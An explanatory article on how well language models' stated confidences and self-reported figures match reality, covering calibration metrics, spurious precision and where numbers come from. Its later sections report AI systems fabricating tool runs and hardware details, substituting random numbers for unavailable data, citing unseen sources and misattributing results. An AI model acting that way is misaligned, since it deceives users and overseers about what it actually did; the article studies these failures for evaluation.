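# Calibration and Overconfidence in the Numbers Language Models Report About Themselves

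## Kinds of stated numbers, and what calibration means

Large language models often write numbers about their own work. A chatbot answering a medical question may add that it is 90% sure, and a coding assistant may report that its new version of a function runs 37.2% faster. A *numerical self-report* is a number that a model gives about its own answer, reliability, effort, conduct or nature. Researchers have mostly studied one kind, *stated confidence*, which is the probability of being right that a model writes in its answer. Their papers usually call it "verbalized confidence".

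Whether such numbers are accurate can be tested, and meteorologists developed many of the tools for doing so decades ago, for rain forecasts. Developers of language models rarely publish the results of such tests. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) examined the public technical reports and model cards of nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but none reported calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy. The paper presents this as an illustration, not a full survey, and names OpenAI's GPT-4 report as an earlier exception.

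### How a model writes a number

A language model handles text as a sequence of *tokens*: words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or short runs of digits. Given the text so far, its final layer computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. The software picks a token, either the likeliest or one from a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the result. An answer of two hundred tokens takes two hundred rounds. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities at each round. For an answer of three tokens, $a$, $b$ and $c$, that is

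$$P(abc)=P(a)\times P(b\mid a)\times P(c\mid a,b)$$

The bar means "given", so the last factor is the probability of $c$ once the model has written $a$ and $b$. All three factors also depend on the prompt. If they are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of 0.36.

Language models generate numbers token by token, as they do words, and the number of tokens depends on how the developer divided up the digits. Qwen models give every digit its own token (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*, 2026), while OpenAI's open models and newer Llama models have a token for each number of one, two or three digits. Token counts from September 2026 in *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) are consistent with three-digit grouping in two Claude models. So some models generate "95" as one token, while others generate "9" and then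 "5". This matters for arithmetic because a model with a token for "347" must arrive at the whole result in one pass (*Modular Arithmetic*, 2025), whereas a single-digit model outputs one digit at a time.

Either way, the model chooses among symbols. Dutulescu and colleagues note that a model's internal representation of "153" comes from the contexts in which that token appeared in training text, and nothing in the standard design places it next to 154. Models still learn a good deal of arithmetic. But a model adds another digit in the same way whether or not the digit is based on a measurement.

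Training has two broad phases. In the first, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The result is a *base model*, which continues whatever text it receives and may follow a question with another question. *Post-training* then turns the base model into an assistant, commonly by combining imitation of example answers, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. Preference tuning shifts the model toward the better of two answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

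A *reasoning model* is one trained by reinforcement learning to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The open Olmo 3 family shows how base, conversational and reasoning models are related. *Olmo 3* (2025) divides base training into three stages, and *Represented but misread* (2026) describes separate lines of post-training from the same 7-billion-parameter base, including one for conversation ("Instruct") and one for explicit reasoning ("Think"). Interpreting a calibration result requires knowing which of these models produced it, because base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, according to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, and post-training tends to worsen that calibration even where it raises accuracy.

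### Stated confidence and token probability

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and a model writes, "Canberra. I am 90% sure." This example involves three probabilities that are easy to confuse. The first is the *token probability* of the answer, which is the probability the model's final layer gave to "Canberra", say 0.97. The second is the stated confidence, 90%, which is part of the text. The third is the probability of the token "90" itself, perhaps 0.4, with the rest spread over "95", "80" and other candidates. This third probability measures how strongly the model favored "90" over the other numbers it could have stated.

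When a model writes a confidence, researchers can also use the probabilities of the other numbers it could have written. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) assigns each of the ten digits that could follow "0." the midpoint of its interval, so "9" counts as 0.95, and averages these midpoints weighted by the digits' probabilities. If "9" has probability 0.6 and "7" has 0.4, the model will most often print 0.9, but the average is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.87.

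The user normally sees only the stated number. Whoever runs the model can also see the token probability, as can customers of a service that exposes it. The token probability measures the chance of a particular continuation, which is not the same as the chance of being right. For example, a model asked for the capital of Australia divides probability between "Canberra" and "It's Canberra", although both are correct.

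The token probability also depends heavily on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, asked five open models for a best guess and a probability on four sets of questions. They then kept the answers, stated confidences and right-or-wrong labels fixed, and remeasured each answer's token probability after different preceding text. The average was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 pairings of model and question set, switching between these two contexts changed whether the stated confidence or the token probability was better calibrated.

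Comparisons between stated confidence and token probability give different results. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), stated confidence had a clearly larger calibration error on a knowledge test in African languages (0.561 against 0.429), while the two were about equal in English. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found similar errors for both measures in GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, with stated confidence often slightly better. They warn, however, that visible reasoning makes the comparison unreliable. Once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", the token "C" becomes very likely as the final answer, however weak the reasoning was.

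Token probabilities and stated confidences are also distributed differently. Fewer than 1% of the token probabilities that Michael and colleagues collected were multiples of 5%, while stated confidences often are. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a whole number from 0 to 100 and found that each model's three most common values made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of its reports. No model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. A finding about token probabilities therefore does not carry over to stated confidences, or vice versa.

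### Four kinds of numerical self-report

Numerical self-reports differ in what would make them true, and therefore in what evidence could check them.

The simplest kind of stated number is *confidence in one answer*, such as "I am 95% sure." In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) elicited such numbers with 200 private multiple-choice questions, on details such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel and the color of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a given day. No single answer can confirm or refute "95%". The figure is accurate if 95% of all the answers given with that confidence are right. A model that has no information about the kiosk and must choose among four colors should report 25%.

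A model can also state *a range around an estimate*, such as "between 40 and 60 thousand vehicles a day, with 90% confidence". Such ranges are well calibrated if 90% of them contain the true value. Statisticians call the share that contain it *coverage*. A range without a stated confidence level is hard to check. LifeEval, a test by Michael and colleagues, uses a related format. The model receives a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables give the actual probability, so even a single stated probability can be compared with a correct value.

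*An estimate of the model's own performance or effort* covers "I get nine in ten of these right" and "this will take about twenty minutes". It is true if it matches the actual count or time, which one long enough test can settle, provided that "these" refers to a definite set of tasks. Such an estimate need not agree with the model's confidence in individual answers. A model could average 81% confidence across a hundred answers and, when asked afterwards how many were right, write 70. It can also be too sure or too unsure of the estimate itself. Michael and colleagues give the example of a student who is convinced that she failed an exam she passed. She underestimates her score and is overconfident in that estimate.

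*A figure presented as measured* implies that a measurement produced it. "This ran 37.2% faster" is true only if someone or something timed both versions and the comparison came out at 37.2%. If the model ran nothing and wrote the figure anyway, the report is false even if a later benchmark happens to give exactly 37.2%. Checking the report therefore means checking the number's *provenance*, in a log or an output file, as well as its value. "I expect this to run about a third faster" is an estimate, which can be checked with a benchmark alone.

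### Calibration and discrimination

The standard theory of calibration deals with confidence in single answers. A model is *calibrated* if a fraction $p$ of the answers it gives with confidence $p$ are right. For example, over many answers given with 75% confidence, three quarters should be correct. *Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever the overall level of confidence. Psychologists who study people's judgments of their own knowledge call discrimination metacognitive sensitivity. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) applies both ideas to language models.

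To illustrate the difference, suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them it states 95% confidence, and 48 of those answers are right. On the other 40 it states 60% confidence, and 24 are right.

The 60% label is correct, since 24 of those 40 answers are right. The 95% label is too high, because only 80% of those answers are right. Overall accuracy is 72 out of 100, and mean confidence is (60 × 95% + 40 × 60%) / 100 = 81%. The model is overconfident by 9 percentage points on average, and the whole gap comes from the answers it labels 95%. Those answers are still right more often than the others, so the labels carry information.

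A second model that gives the same 100 answers but attaches 72% to every one is perfectly calibrated, since 72 of them are right. But it has no discrimination, because its numbers don't help a user tell which 28 answers to distrust. Weather forecasters have long known this case. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, observes that the long-run frequency of an event is always a reliable forecast of it, though few people would find that forecast informative.

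*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) describes the opposite case, a hypothetical respondent who gives 100% to every correct answer and 99% to every wrong one. The numbers separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, so a user who had worked out the pattern could pick out every error, but one who took the numbers at face value would believe a great many false statements. Poor calibration leads users to misread the numbers, while a complete lack of discrimination means the numbers can't help them tell which answers are more likely to be right.

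### Measuring the gap

The simplest measure is the *signed gap*, which is mean confidence minus accuracy. For the 100 answers it is 0.81 − 0.72 = +0.09, and the plus sign indicates overconfidence. Errors in opposite directions can cancel. If 33 of the 40 answers at 60% had been right instead of 24, accuracy would have been 81% and the gap zero, even though both labels would have been wrong.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) avoids the cancellation. It sorts answers into $M$ groups, usually called bins, of similar confidence, takes the absolute difference between accuracy and mean confidence in each, and averages the differences in proportion to group size:

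$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m-\mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|$$

In the example, ECE is 0.6 × |0.80 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.09. It equals the signed gap here because no group is underconfident. In the variant with 33 right answers, the signed gap is zero but ECE is 0.18.

Real confidences rarely fall into two groups, so the analyst has to choose the bins. Ten bins of equal width are common, and Michael and colleagues add an eleventh for answers at exactly 100%. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that the result depends on the choice of bins, which papers seldom justify. Chance alone will also usually push the ECE of a small sample above zero.

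A more serious weakness of ECE is that it is zero for the model that reports 72% for every answer. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in practice. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, they tested up to 20 models on scientific questions and found that the token probabilities of many instruction-tuned models cluster near certainty. They point out that if the probabilities cluster near the model's average accuracy, ECE is low even though they give almost no information about any particular answer. A low ECE is therefore of little use without checking how spread out the confidences are.

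The usual measure of discrimination is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means no separation, and 1 means perfect separation. The example has 72 right and 28 wrong answers, which makes 2,016 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 768 pairs, the wrong answer does in 288, and 960 are ties. AUROC is therefore (768 + 480) / 2,016, or about 0.62.

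AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so changing every 95% to 80% would not affect it if the order stayed the same. AUROC also tends to be higher for models that are better at the task, because they have more to base their confidence on. Servajean and Servajean therefore recommend comparing models with meta-d′, a measure from psychology that accounts for skill at the task.

### The Brier score

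The meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950 a score that responds to calibration and discrimination together. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. In the example, each of the 48 right answers at 95% adds 0.05² = 0.0025, and each of the 12 wrong ones adds 0.95² = 0.9025. At 60%, each right answer adds 0.16 and each wrong one adds 0.36. The total is 20.55, which divided by 100 answers gives a score of 0.2055. More than half of the total comes from the 12 wrong answers at 95%.

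The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that its expected value is best when the forecaster states the true probability. If no other statement does equally well, it is strictly proper, in the terms of Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. The proof is short. Let an answer have a true probability $p$ of being right, and let the model state $q$. The expected score is

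$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The last term does not depend on $q$. The squared term is zero when $q=p$ and positive otherwise, so overstating or understating the probability makes the expected score worse. When $p=0.8$, stating 80% gives an expected score of 0.16, and stating 95% gives 0.1825.

The Brier score is lowest in expectation when a forecaster states the true probability, but not every plausible-looking score has this property. If the score is the absolute difference instead of the squared difference, its expected value is $p(1-q)+(1-p)q$, where $p$ is the true probability and $q$ is the stated one. For $p=0.8$ that equals $0.8-0.6q$, which is lowest at $q=1$, so a forecaster does best by rounding 80% up to certainty. The Brier score's property also explains why some researchers use it as a reward in training.

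The score splits into parts. Murphy showed in 1973 that it equals a calibration term, minus a resolution term, plus an uncertainty term, and Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, gives the formulas. For groups of answers with the same stated confidence $p_k$, with $a_k$ for the accuracy in each group and $\bar a$ for overall accuracy, they amount to

$$\mathrm{BS}=\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(p_k-a_k)^2-\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(a_k-\bar a)^2+\bar a(1-\bar a)$$

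The calibration term, which forecasters call reliability, is the average squared distance between label and accuracy, and smaller is better. In the example it is 0.6 × 0.15² = 0.0135. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between the groups, and larger is better. It is the part of the score that reflects discrimination, and in the example it is 0.6 × 0.08² + 0.4 × 0.12² = 0.0096. Uncertainty depends only on the share of answers that are right, and here it is 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.2016. The score is the calibration term minus resolution plus uncertainty, or 0.0135 − 0.0096 + 0.2016 = 0.2055.

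*Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) explains these terms by comparing a forecast with two others. The first always states the overall accuracy, and its score equals the uncertainty term. The second, a *recalibrated* version of the original, replaces each stated confidence with the accuracy observed at that level, so that 95% becomes 80%. All four columns below refer to the same 100 answers, 72 of them right.

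| Stated confidences | Signed gap | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 at 95%, 40 at 60% | +0.09 | 0.09 | 0.62 | 0.2055 |
| All at 72% | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.2016 |
| 60 at 80%, 40 at 60% (recalibrated) | 0 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.1920 |
| Right answers at 100%, wrong ones at 99% | +0.28 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.2744 |

The original model does slightly worse than the constant 72%. Siegert calls a forecast useful only if its Brier score is below the uncertainty term, which requires resolution to exceed the calibration error. The model's resolution is 0.0096 and its calibration error is 0.0135. In Siegert's artificial example, a forecaster gives exactly the right probability in five situations out of six but states 100% in the sixth, where the true probability is 55%. That error alone makes the forecasts worse than a constant. In the 100-answer case, recalibration alone lowers the model's Brier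 score to 0.1920. Recalibration cannot improve the constant forecast, because that forecast gives every answer the same probability.

In real models too, one confidence signal can discriminate better than another but be worse calibrated. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions that require several facts. They compared the average token probability of its answers with the stated confidence of a second version, whose training reward included the Brier score. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 63.0% and 62.1%. The token probability discriminated slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.72 against 0.69, but its ECE was 0.36 against 0.03. Its Brier score was 0.36, against 0.21 for the stated confidence. A constant forecast at either model's accuracy would score between 0.23 and 0.24, so only the stated confidence passes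 Siegert's test.

The Brier score's uncertainty term depends on accuracy, so the score is not a pure measure of calibration, although papers sometimes treat it as one. In the results of ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right on 82.7% of the questions and scored 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question was right on 70.5% and scored 0.105. Giving every question the same confidence, equal to overall accuracy, would score about 0.143 for the model and about 0.208 for the volunteer. The volunteer's actual score was lower than this baseline by roughly a half, and the model's by a little over a quarter.

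## What precision claims, and where unfounded digits come from

A coding assistant that reports a speedup of 37.2% has written three significant digits, and the last one is useful only if some evidence supports it. *Precision* here means the fineness of the number given: 37.2% is more precise than 37%, which is more precise than "about 40%". (In laboratories the word often means something else, how closely repeated measurements agree.)

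### Accuracy, confidence and precision

Accuracy is closeness to the truth, and a precise number can be less accurate than a coarse one. If two towns are 412 kilometers apart, "about 400" is off by 12 and "387.4" by nearly 25. Confidence is separate from both precision and accuracy. A model could write "387.4 kilometers" and add that it is only 30% sure of being within 10 kilometers of the true distance. *Overprecision* means being too sure that an estimate is accurate, and it can occur even with round numbers, as in "certainly between 390 and 400".

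By the ordinary rounding convention, 37.2% means a value between 37.15% and 37.25%, a range one tenth of a percentage point wide. If "about 40%" covers 35% to 45%, its range is a hundred times wider. Each extra digit narrows the range tenfold, so justifying it requires evidence ten times as precise.

A real measurement may not be that fine. Suppose a developer times the old version of a program once, at 10.0 seconds, and the new version once, at 6.28 seconds. Running time has fallen by 37.2%. But if timings on this machine typically vary by 0.3 seconds from run to run, the standard error of that reduction is

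$$0.628\times\sqrt{\left(\frac{0.3}{10}\right)^2+\left(\frac{0.3}{6.28}\right)^2}\approx 0.035$$

or 3.5 percentage points. An honest report would be "somewhere between 30% and 44%". Averaging ten runs of each version would cut the standard error to about 1.1 points, which justifies "about 37%" but still not the ".2". *Fabricated precision* therefore includes surplus digits on a genuine measurement as well as figures that someone or something made up entirely.

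In *From FAIR to AWARE*, Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026) catalog 28 incidents in four AI systems that their group built for climate and other Earth-science data. In one, a system reported a drought frequency of about 0.30 events a year to three decimal places. The data didn't support that precision, because the figure came from only three climate models, with a single run each and no bias correction. The value was the same under two emission scenarios, and the drying was slightly stronger in the one with lower emissions, which indicated that the result was noise. The reviewers' remedy was to state the number of models and the lack of bias correction with every projected figure.

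### Why an exact figure implies a measurement

The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that people in conversation expect each other to follow certain maxims. Two of them apply directly to numbers: speakers should give as much information as the purpose requires and no more, and they should not say things for which they lack adequate evidence. These expectations let listeners infer more than the words literally state, and Grice called such inferences *implicatures*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* explains that the maxims can conflict, because a speaker may have to choose between saying less than the listener wants and saying something without sufficient evidence.

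A colleague who has not run a benchmark can resolve that conflict by saying "about 40% faster". A colleague who says "37.2% faster" seems to have evidence for the decimal and a reason to mention it, so the listener infers that there was a benchmark even though the sentence doesn't mention one.

In *Pragmatic Halos*, Lasersohn (1999) argues that if Mary arrived fifteen seconds after three, "Mary arrived at three o'clock" is strictly false but close enough to the truth for most purposes. He describes three o'clock as having a "halo" of times that differ from it only in ways that don't matter in the context. Words such as "exactly", which he calls slack regulators, shrink the halo. A decimal point arguably works in a similar way, since a speaker who saw no relevant difference between 33% and 37% would have little reason to write 37.2%.

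Lasersohn's account doesn't explain why a round number should have a wider halo than an exact one. Krifka's *Approximate Interpretations of Number Words* starts with a road sign near Zurich airport that announces a stop sign in 103 meters. Visitors find it comically exact, though nobody would notice a sign that said 100. Krifka explains the difference by what else the speaker could have said. Suppose a listener hears "thirty-eight" and wonders if it means "roughly thirty-eight", within about 10%. A speaker who meant that could equally have said thirty-six or forty-one, and would have preferred "forty", the shortest of the candidates. Since the speaker didn't say "forty", the listener concludes that thirty-eight is exact.

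"Forty" passes the test whether it is read as exact or approximate. The approximate reading is then more likely to be true, because it covers more values. Krifka puts the probability at 0.08 for the approximate range and 0.01 for exactly 40, assuming every whole number from 1 to 100 is equally likely.

"Forty-five minutes" sounds more approximate than "forty minutes" even though it is longer, and "twenty-four hours" sounds more approximate than "twenty-three". Krifka proposes that speakers prefer prominent units, such as three quarters of an hour or a day, as well as short expressions. Whether a number is round depends on the scale, and for percentages the prominent values include multiples of five and ten.

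Recent experiments support only half of this theory. Katzir and Ariel (2026), in *Don’t overthink! Round number expressions are interpreted sharp*, first asked 420 people whether a sentence was a reasonable description of a fact. Participants more readily accepted "30 marbles" for 33 marbles than "32 marbles" for 35, so they know that speakers round. In a second experiment, 236 people read a sentence such as "There are 30 marbles in the red bowl" and judged whether, according to the speaker, there were 27–33 marbles. They accepted the range about 10% of the time when the number was unmodified, with almost no difference between round and exact numbers, and 86% of the time when the sentence said "about 30".

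The next experiment replaced the range with the looser paraphrase "close to 30" and dropped a training phase that might have biased the answers. Acceptance for unmodified numbers rose to 37%, again with no reliable difference between round and exact ones. These experiments tested counts of objects without any context, and measurements may leave more room for approximation. Still, a bare "40%" is a poor way to signal an estimate, and "about 40%" is much safer because "about" explicitly marks the number as approximate.

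All these inferences assume that a speaker needs a reason to give the longer or less prominent number. A language model needs no such reason, so although it is sensible to infer that a careful colleague's exact figure was measured, the same inference can fail with a model.

### Where a number came from

The remedy is to establish a number's provenance directly. Five classes cover most cases.

| Provenance | What the number rests on | What could confirm it |
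|---|---|---|
| Measured | A timer, instrument or count, in a run that took place | A log or output file from that run |
| Calculated | Arithmetic on other numbers | The inputs and the steps |
| Recalled | Text from training, or a document the model looked up | A source with the same figure for the same quantity, place and date |
| Estimated | A judgment from related information | The related information, and later comparison with the truth |
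| Invented | Nothing that bears on the quantity | Nothing, although the value may be right by luck |

In practice, a number often fits more than one of these classes. In one incident that Kuznetsov and colleagues recorded, a climate-information system told a user that an inland city was "approximately 392 kilometres from the nearest coastline". The data supplied to the model contained no such distance, but the figure was roughly right. It probably came from general knowledge of geography in the model's training, which would make "about 400 kilometers" a legitimate estimate. Nothing supported the extra precision of 392, though, and the word "approximately" did little to correct the impression that the model had looked the figure up. Readers could not tell the figure from numbers in the output that did come from the data, and one who relied on the next such figure could be badly wrong.

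A *calculation from invented inputs* is harder to spot because every visible step may be correct. After downloads failed, agents in two of the group's systems generated random numbers and stored them in variables named as if they held climate-model output. An average of those numbers would contain no information about the climate, even if the arithmetic were perfect. A calculated figure is therefore no better founded than its worst essential input. The developers now have a program that scans the agents' code for this pattern and stops the run if it finds it. In early development, they also found invented lookup tables, published with high confidence, that cited real datasets even though nobody had derived the tables from them.

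A *remembered figure for the wrong year* has a source, but the source describes something else. A model asked for a town's current population might give the exact count from a census fifteen years ago. Retrieval can go wrong in the same way. One of the Earth-science systems was asked for 2019 measurements from Argo floats, which drift through the ocean recording temperature and salinity, and it returned good records from 2006 with no sign of the mismatch. Saying that a figure was recalled therefore only partly establishes its provenance, since the quantity, place and date must also match the request.

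A pipeline can also apply the wrong operation to sound inputs. One subtracted an observation-based reconstruction of past weather from a climate model's projection of the future and reported the difference as climate change. The arithmetic was correct, but the difference also included the model's standing bias relative to the reconstruction, so it did not measure climate change alone.

### Invented measurements and test runs

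In 2025 the research lab Transluce tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model and found that it frequently made up actions, including uses of a code tool. When a user asked how it had measured a running time, the model falsely claimed to have timed the code on a laptop outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers over. It specified a 2021 MacBook Pro with 32 GB of memory, macOS 13.2 and Python 3.11.1. The lab found similar behavior in o1 and o3-mini. Asking a model where a figure came from is therefore a weak check, because the answer can be as exact and unfounded as the figure itself.

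Later agents usually have tools and run experiments, which changes the typical error. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) studied research papers written by nine AI agents, each of which had tackled fifteen open problems in the computational and physical sciences. A language model had already audited the 135 submissions for integrity and passed only 21. Of those, 11 came from GPT-6 Astra and none from the three open-weight models. Submissions failed mostly because of mismatches between the paper and the work behind it, such as numbers the auditor could not trace. They almost never failed the criteria for overt cheating, such as hard-coded results.

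To find out where the untraceable numbers came from, the researchers hand-labeled 256 numerical claims from 18 submissions, using the agents' own result files. Roughly four in five of the claims without proper support used values that were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. The remaining fifth had no source in the files, but the agents didn't necessarily invent those values, because an agent may have computed a value and failed to save it.

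The distinction between *misattribution* and missing sources matters for checking because an automatic search of the files for the reported number accepted 87% to 95% of the misattributed ones. A sentence in one paper gave an experimental result as 0.1000, a value that occurred 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match was a configuration setting. By contrast, another sentence reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits, and the files contained 0.87487 under a label for the same quantity.

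One checker compares the words around a reported number with the labels around each matching value, then does the same for ten nearby false values. It certifies the claim only if the reported number scores better than all ten. Human labels confirmed 78 of the 85 claims it certified. But it certified only about a quarter of all claims, and most of the uncertified claims that people examined were traceable (57% in one sample and 72% in the other). Failing to trace a number is therefore a reason to look further, but it doesn't establish that an agent made the number up.

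The sample is small and comes from one benchmark, so "four in five" may not hold for other agents or tasks. An earlier benchmark, MLR-Bench, reported fabricated or invalidated results in about 80% of inspected cases. That figure combines fabrication with other failures, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues argue that earlier studies generally did not separate fabrication from misattribution.

A model can also report accurate numbers alongside unfounded statements. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a session in September 2026 in which Claude Fable 5 helped to prepare the paper itself. The model presented correct tables from the result files together with three unsupported claims about how the paper was organized. It acknowledged this after the author checked the source documents. This is a single observation, and the unsupported claims were not numerical, but it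 shows why verifying a table does not justify trusting the sentences around it.

Models can refuse an explicit request to falsify a result. In a test from *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a supervisor told two agents to change a recorded result from 0.710 to 0.850 because the lower value contradicted a hypothesis. Both refused and left the file alone. Kimi K2.6 described the request as scientific misconduct but missed a point because the automatic grader required a particular phrase. An explicit order to alter data is easy to recognize as wrong. In the Earth-science incidents, however, nobody asked for a false number, and the agent was missing a piece of data it needed to finish its task.

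### How unfounded digits arise

A plausible explanation has three steps, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The process starts when the request or format requires a number. In a pilot for their study of confidence scales, Dai and Wang did not require whole numbers, and about 8% of responses gave a decimal or a range, such as "85–90". Their final prompt ruled those answers out. This is direct evidence that a format can remove an expression of uncertainty that a model would otherwise have given.

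The evidence that demanding an answer leads a system to invent one comes from individual cases. In one Earth-science session, data extraction failed and left the results table empty, but the system still wrote a fluent final answer with no warning. In another, an agent tried every route to a cloud archive, was stopped by a payment page, and made up the fields it couldn't download. A third task called for daily statistics, but the available data were monthly averages, and the report drew daily conclusions anyway. Kuznetsov and colleagues warn that their catalog cannot be used to infer rates. It also has no comparison group in which systems did the same tasks with an easy way to answer "unavailable". The developers sensibly added that option to some of their tools, but the catalog doesn't measure how much it helped.

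Halstead and Westover document the same pattern in requests that exceed a model's abilities, where models sometimes claim to have completed the task anyway. They asked o3-mini for the result of a piece of code, stressing that the answer mattered and that the model must carry out the algorithm exactly. They read o3-mini's written reasoning as evidence of intentional deception, and suspect that OpenAI's safety training method contributes to it. They add that in models without visible reasoning, it can be unclear whether the cause is deception, a tendency to please the user or an ordinary false statement.

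Unfounded digits may also come from the training text. Performance reports, scientific abstracts and product pages are full of numbers with decimals, so a model trained to continue such texts should be likely to produce phrases like "37.2% faster". This explanation fits how the models learn, but it is conjecture. Confirming it would require changing how exact the figures in the training text are and observing the effect on the output. The available evidence is circumstantial. In one literature-review session, 7 of the 21 article identifiers that an agent cited had never appeared in its search results, and some had formatting errors that Kuznetsov and colleagues recognized as typical of remembered training text. This suggests that the agent was imitating the form of a reference, and models may produce digits in a measurement the same way.

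Finally, *the model produces the digits with no error estimate attached*, because token-by-token generation does not stop a number at the last digit the evidence supports. The model may have some internal information about its uncertainty, but that information need not affect how many digits it writes.

Once a model has written a figure, the text it generates next has to continue from that figure and may defend it. One climate system sent latitude and longitude to a biodiversity database in the wrong order for more than two years, so it received species from the wrong part of the planet. When the database returned a deep-sea fish for a question about an inland garden, the language model explained that the fish "signals proximity to marine systems". The error repeatedly passed casual review, though whether such explanations make people less likely to notice errors is a separate question.

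### Round confidence values

Most confidences that models state are round numbers, while invented benchmark results usually are not. Dai and Wang have studied this rounding in the most detail. They gave six models 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU (a test of knowledge in 57 subjects), 1,319 grade-school math problems from GSM8K, and 817 questions from TruthfulQA (which targets common misconceptions). They asked the models for an answer and a whole number from 0 ("no confidence at all") to 100 ("absolute certainty"). The models always generated the most likely token.

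| Model | Most common value | Share of reports | Accuracy at that value | Share of top three values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 79% | 92.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 79% | 78.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 76% | 81.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 83% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 71% | 90.3% |

These are averages over the three sets of questions. Every model was overconfident at the confidence value it stated most often, by 10 to 29 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 for more than two thirds of its answers and was right on 79% of those. It was right on 78% of all questions, so users could learn almost nothing from a stated 100 about which answers to trust.

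That last result conflicts with another figure in the same paper, an AUROC of 0.79 for Gemini, which would indicate fairly good discrimination. If the values in the table are correct, about 65% of Gemini's wrong answers also carried a confidence of 100, so no right answer could rank above them. Even if the remaining answers were in perfect order, AUROC could reach only about 0.57 for all questions together, or 0.62 as an average of the three sets. The figures for Qwen3-30B have a milder version of the same problem. The accuracies on GSM8K, 78% for GPT-5.2 and 75% for Gemini, are also strangely low for grade-school arithmetic. At least some of the published numbers must be wrong, and the results on discrimination deserve more caution than the finding that models repeat a few round values.

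The study's main experiment varied the confidence scale. Models used scales of 0–5, 0–10, 0–20, 0–50 and 0–100, and the study added a seventh model, Llama 3 8B, to check a different architecture. It measured meta-d′ divided by d′, the corresponding measure for the task itself. This ratio is 1 when the confidences capture all the information reflected in the answers, and 0 when they capture none. The average rose from 0.70 on the 0–5 scale to 0.77 on 0–10 and 0.82 on 0–20, then fell to 0.77 on 0–50 and 0.76 on 0–100. All seven models did best on 0–20. Moving from 0–100 to 0–20 raised the ratio from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick. Calibration also improved, with ECE falling from 0.08 to 0.05 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.15 to 0.11 for Gemini.

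A step on the 0–20 scale equals five points on the 0–100 scale. Since 94.2% of GPT-5.2's reports on the 0–100 scale were multiples of five, the model rarely used the extra levels. Its reports were more varied on the 0–20 scale. On MMLU, their entropy, a measure of variety, rose from 1.48 bits on the 0–100 scale to 2.85 bits on the 0–20 scale, where equal use of all 21 values would give 4.39 bits.

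Other changes to the scale made matters worse. When the lowest permitted value was 60, labeled "no confidence", the models should have spread their answers from 60 to 100. Their answers stayed near the top, and GPT-5.2's ratio fell from 0.92 to 0.69. On a scale from 3 to 38, only 7 of the 36 whole numbers are multiples of five, but they made up at least 58% of every model's reports. Between 8.6% and 21.2% of responses fell clearly outside the permitted range. Lowering the maximum from 100 to 97 reduced the ratio slightly for every model.

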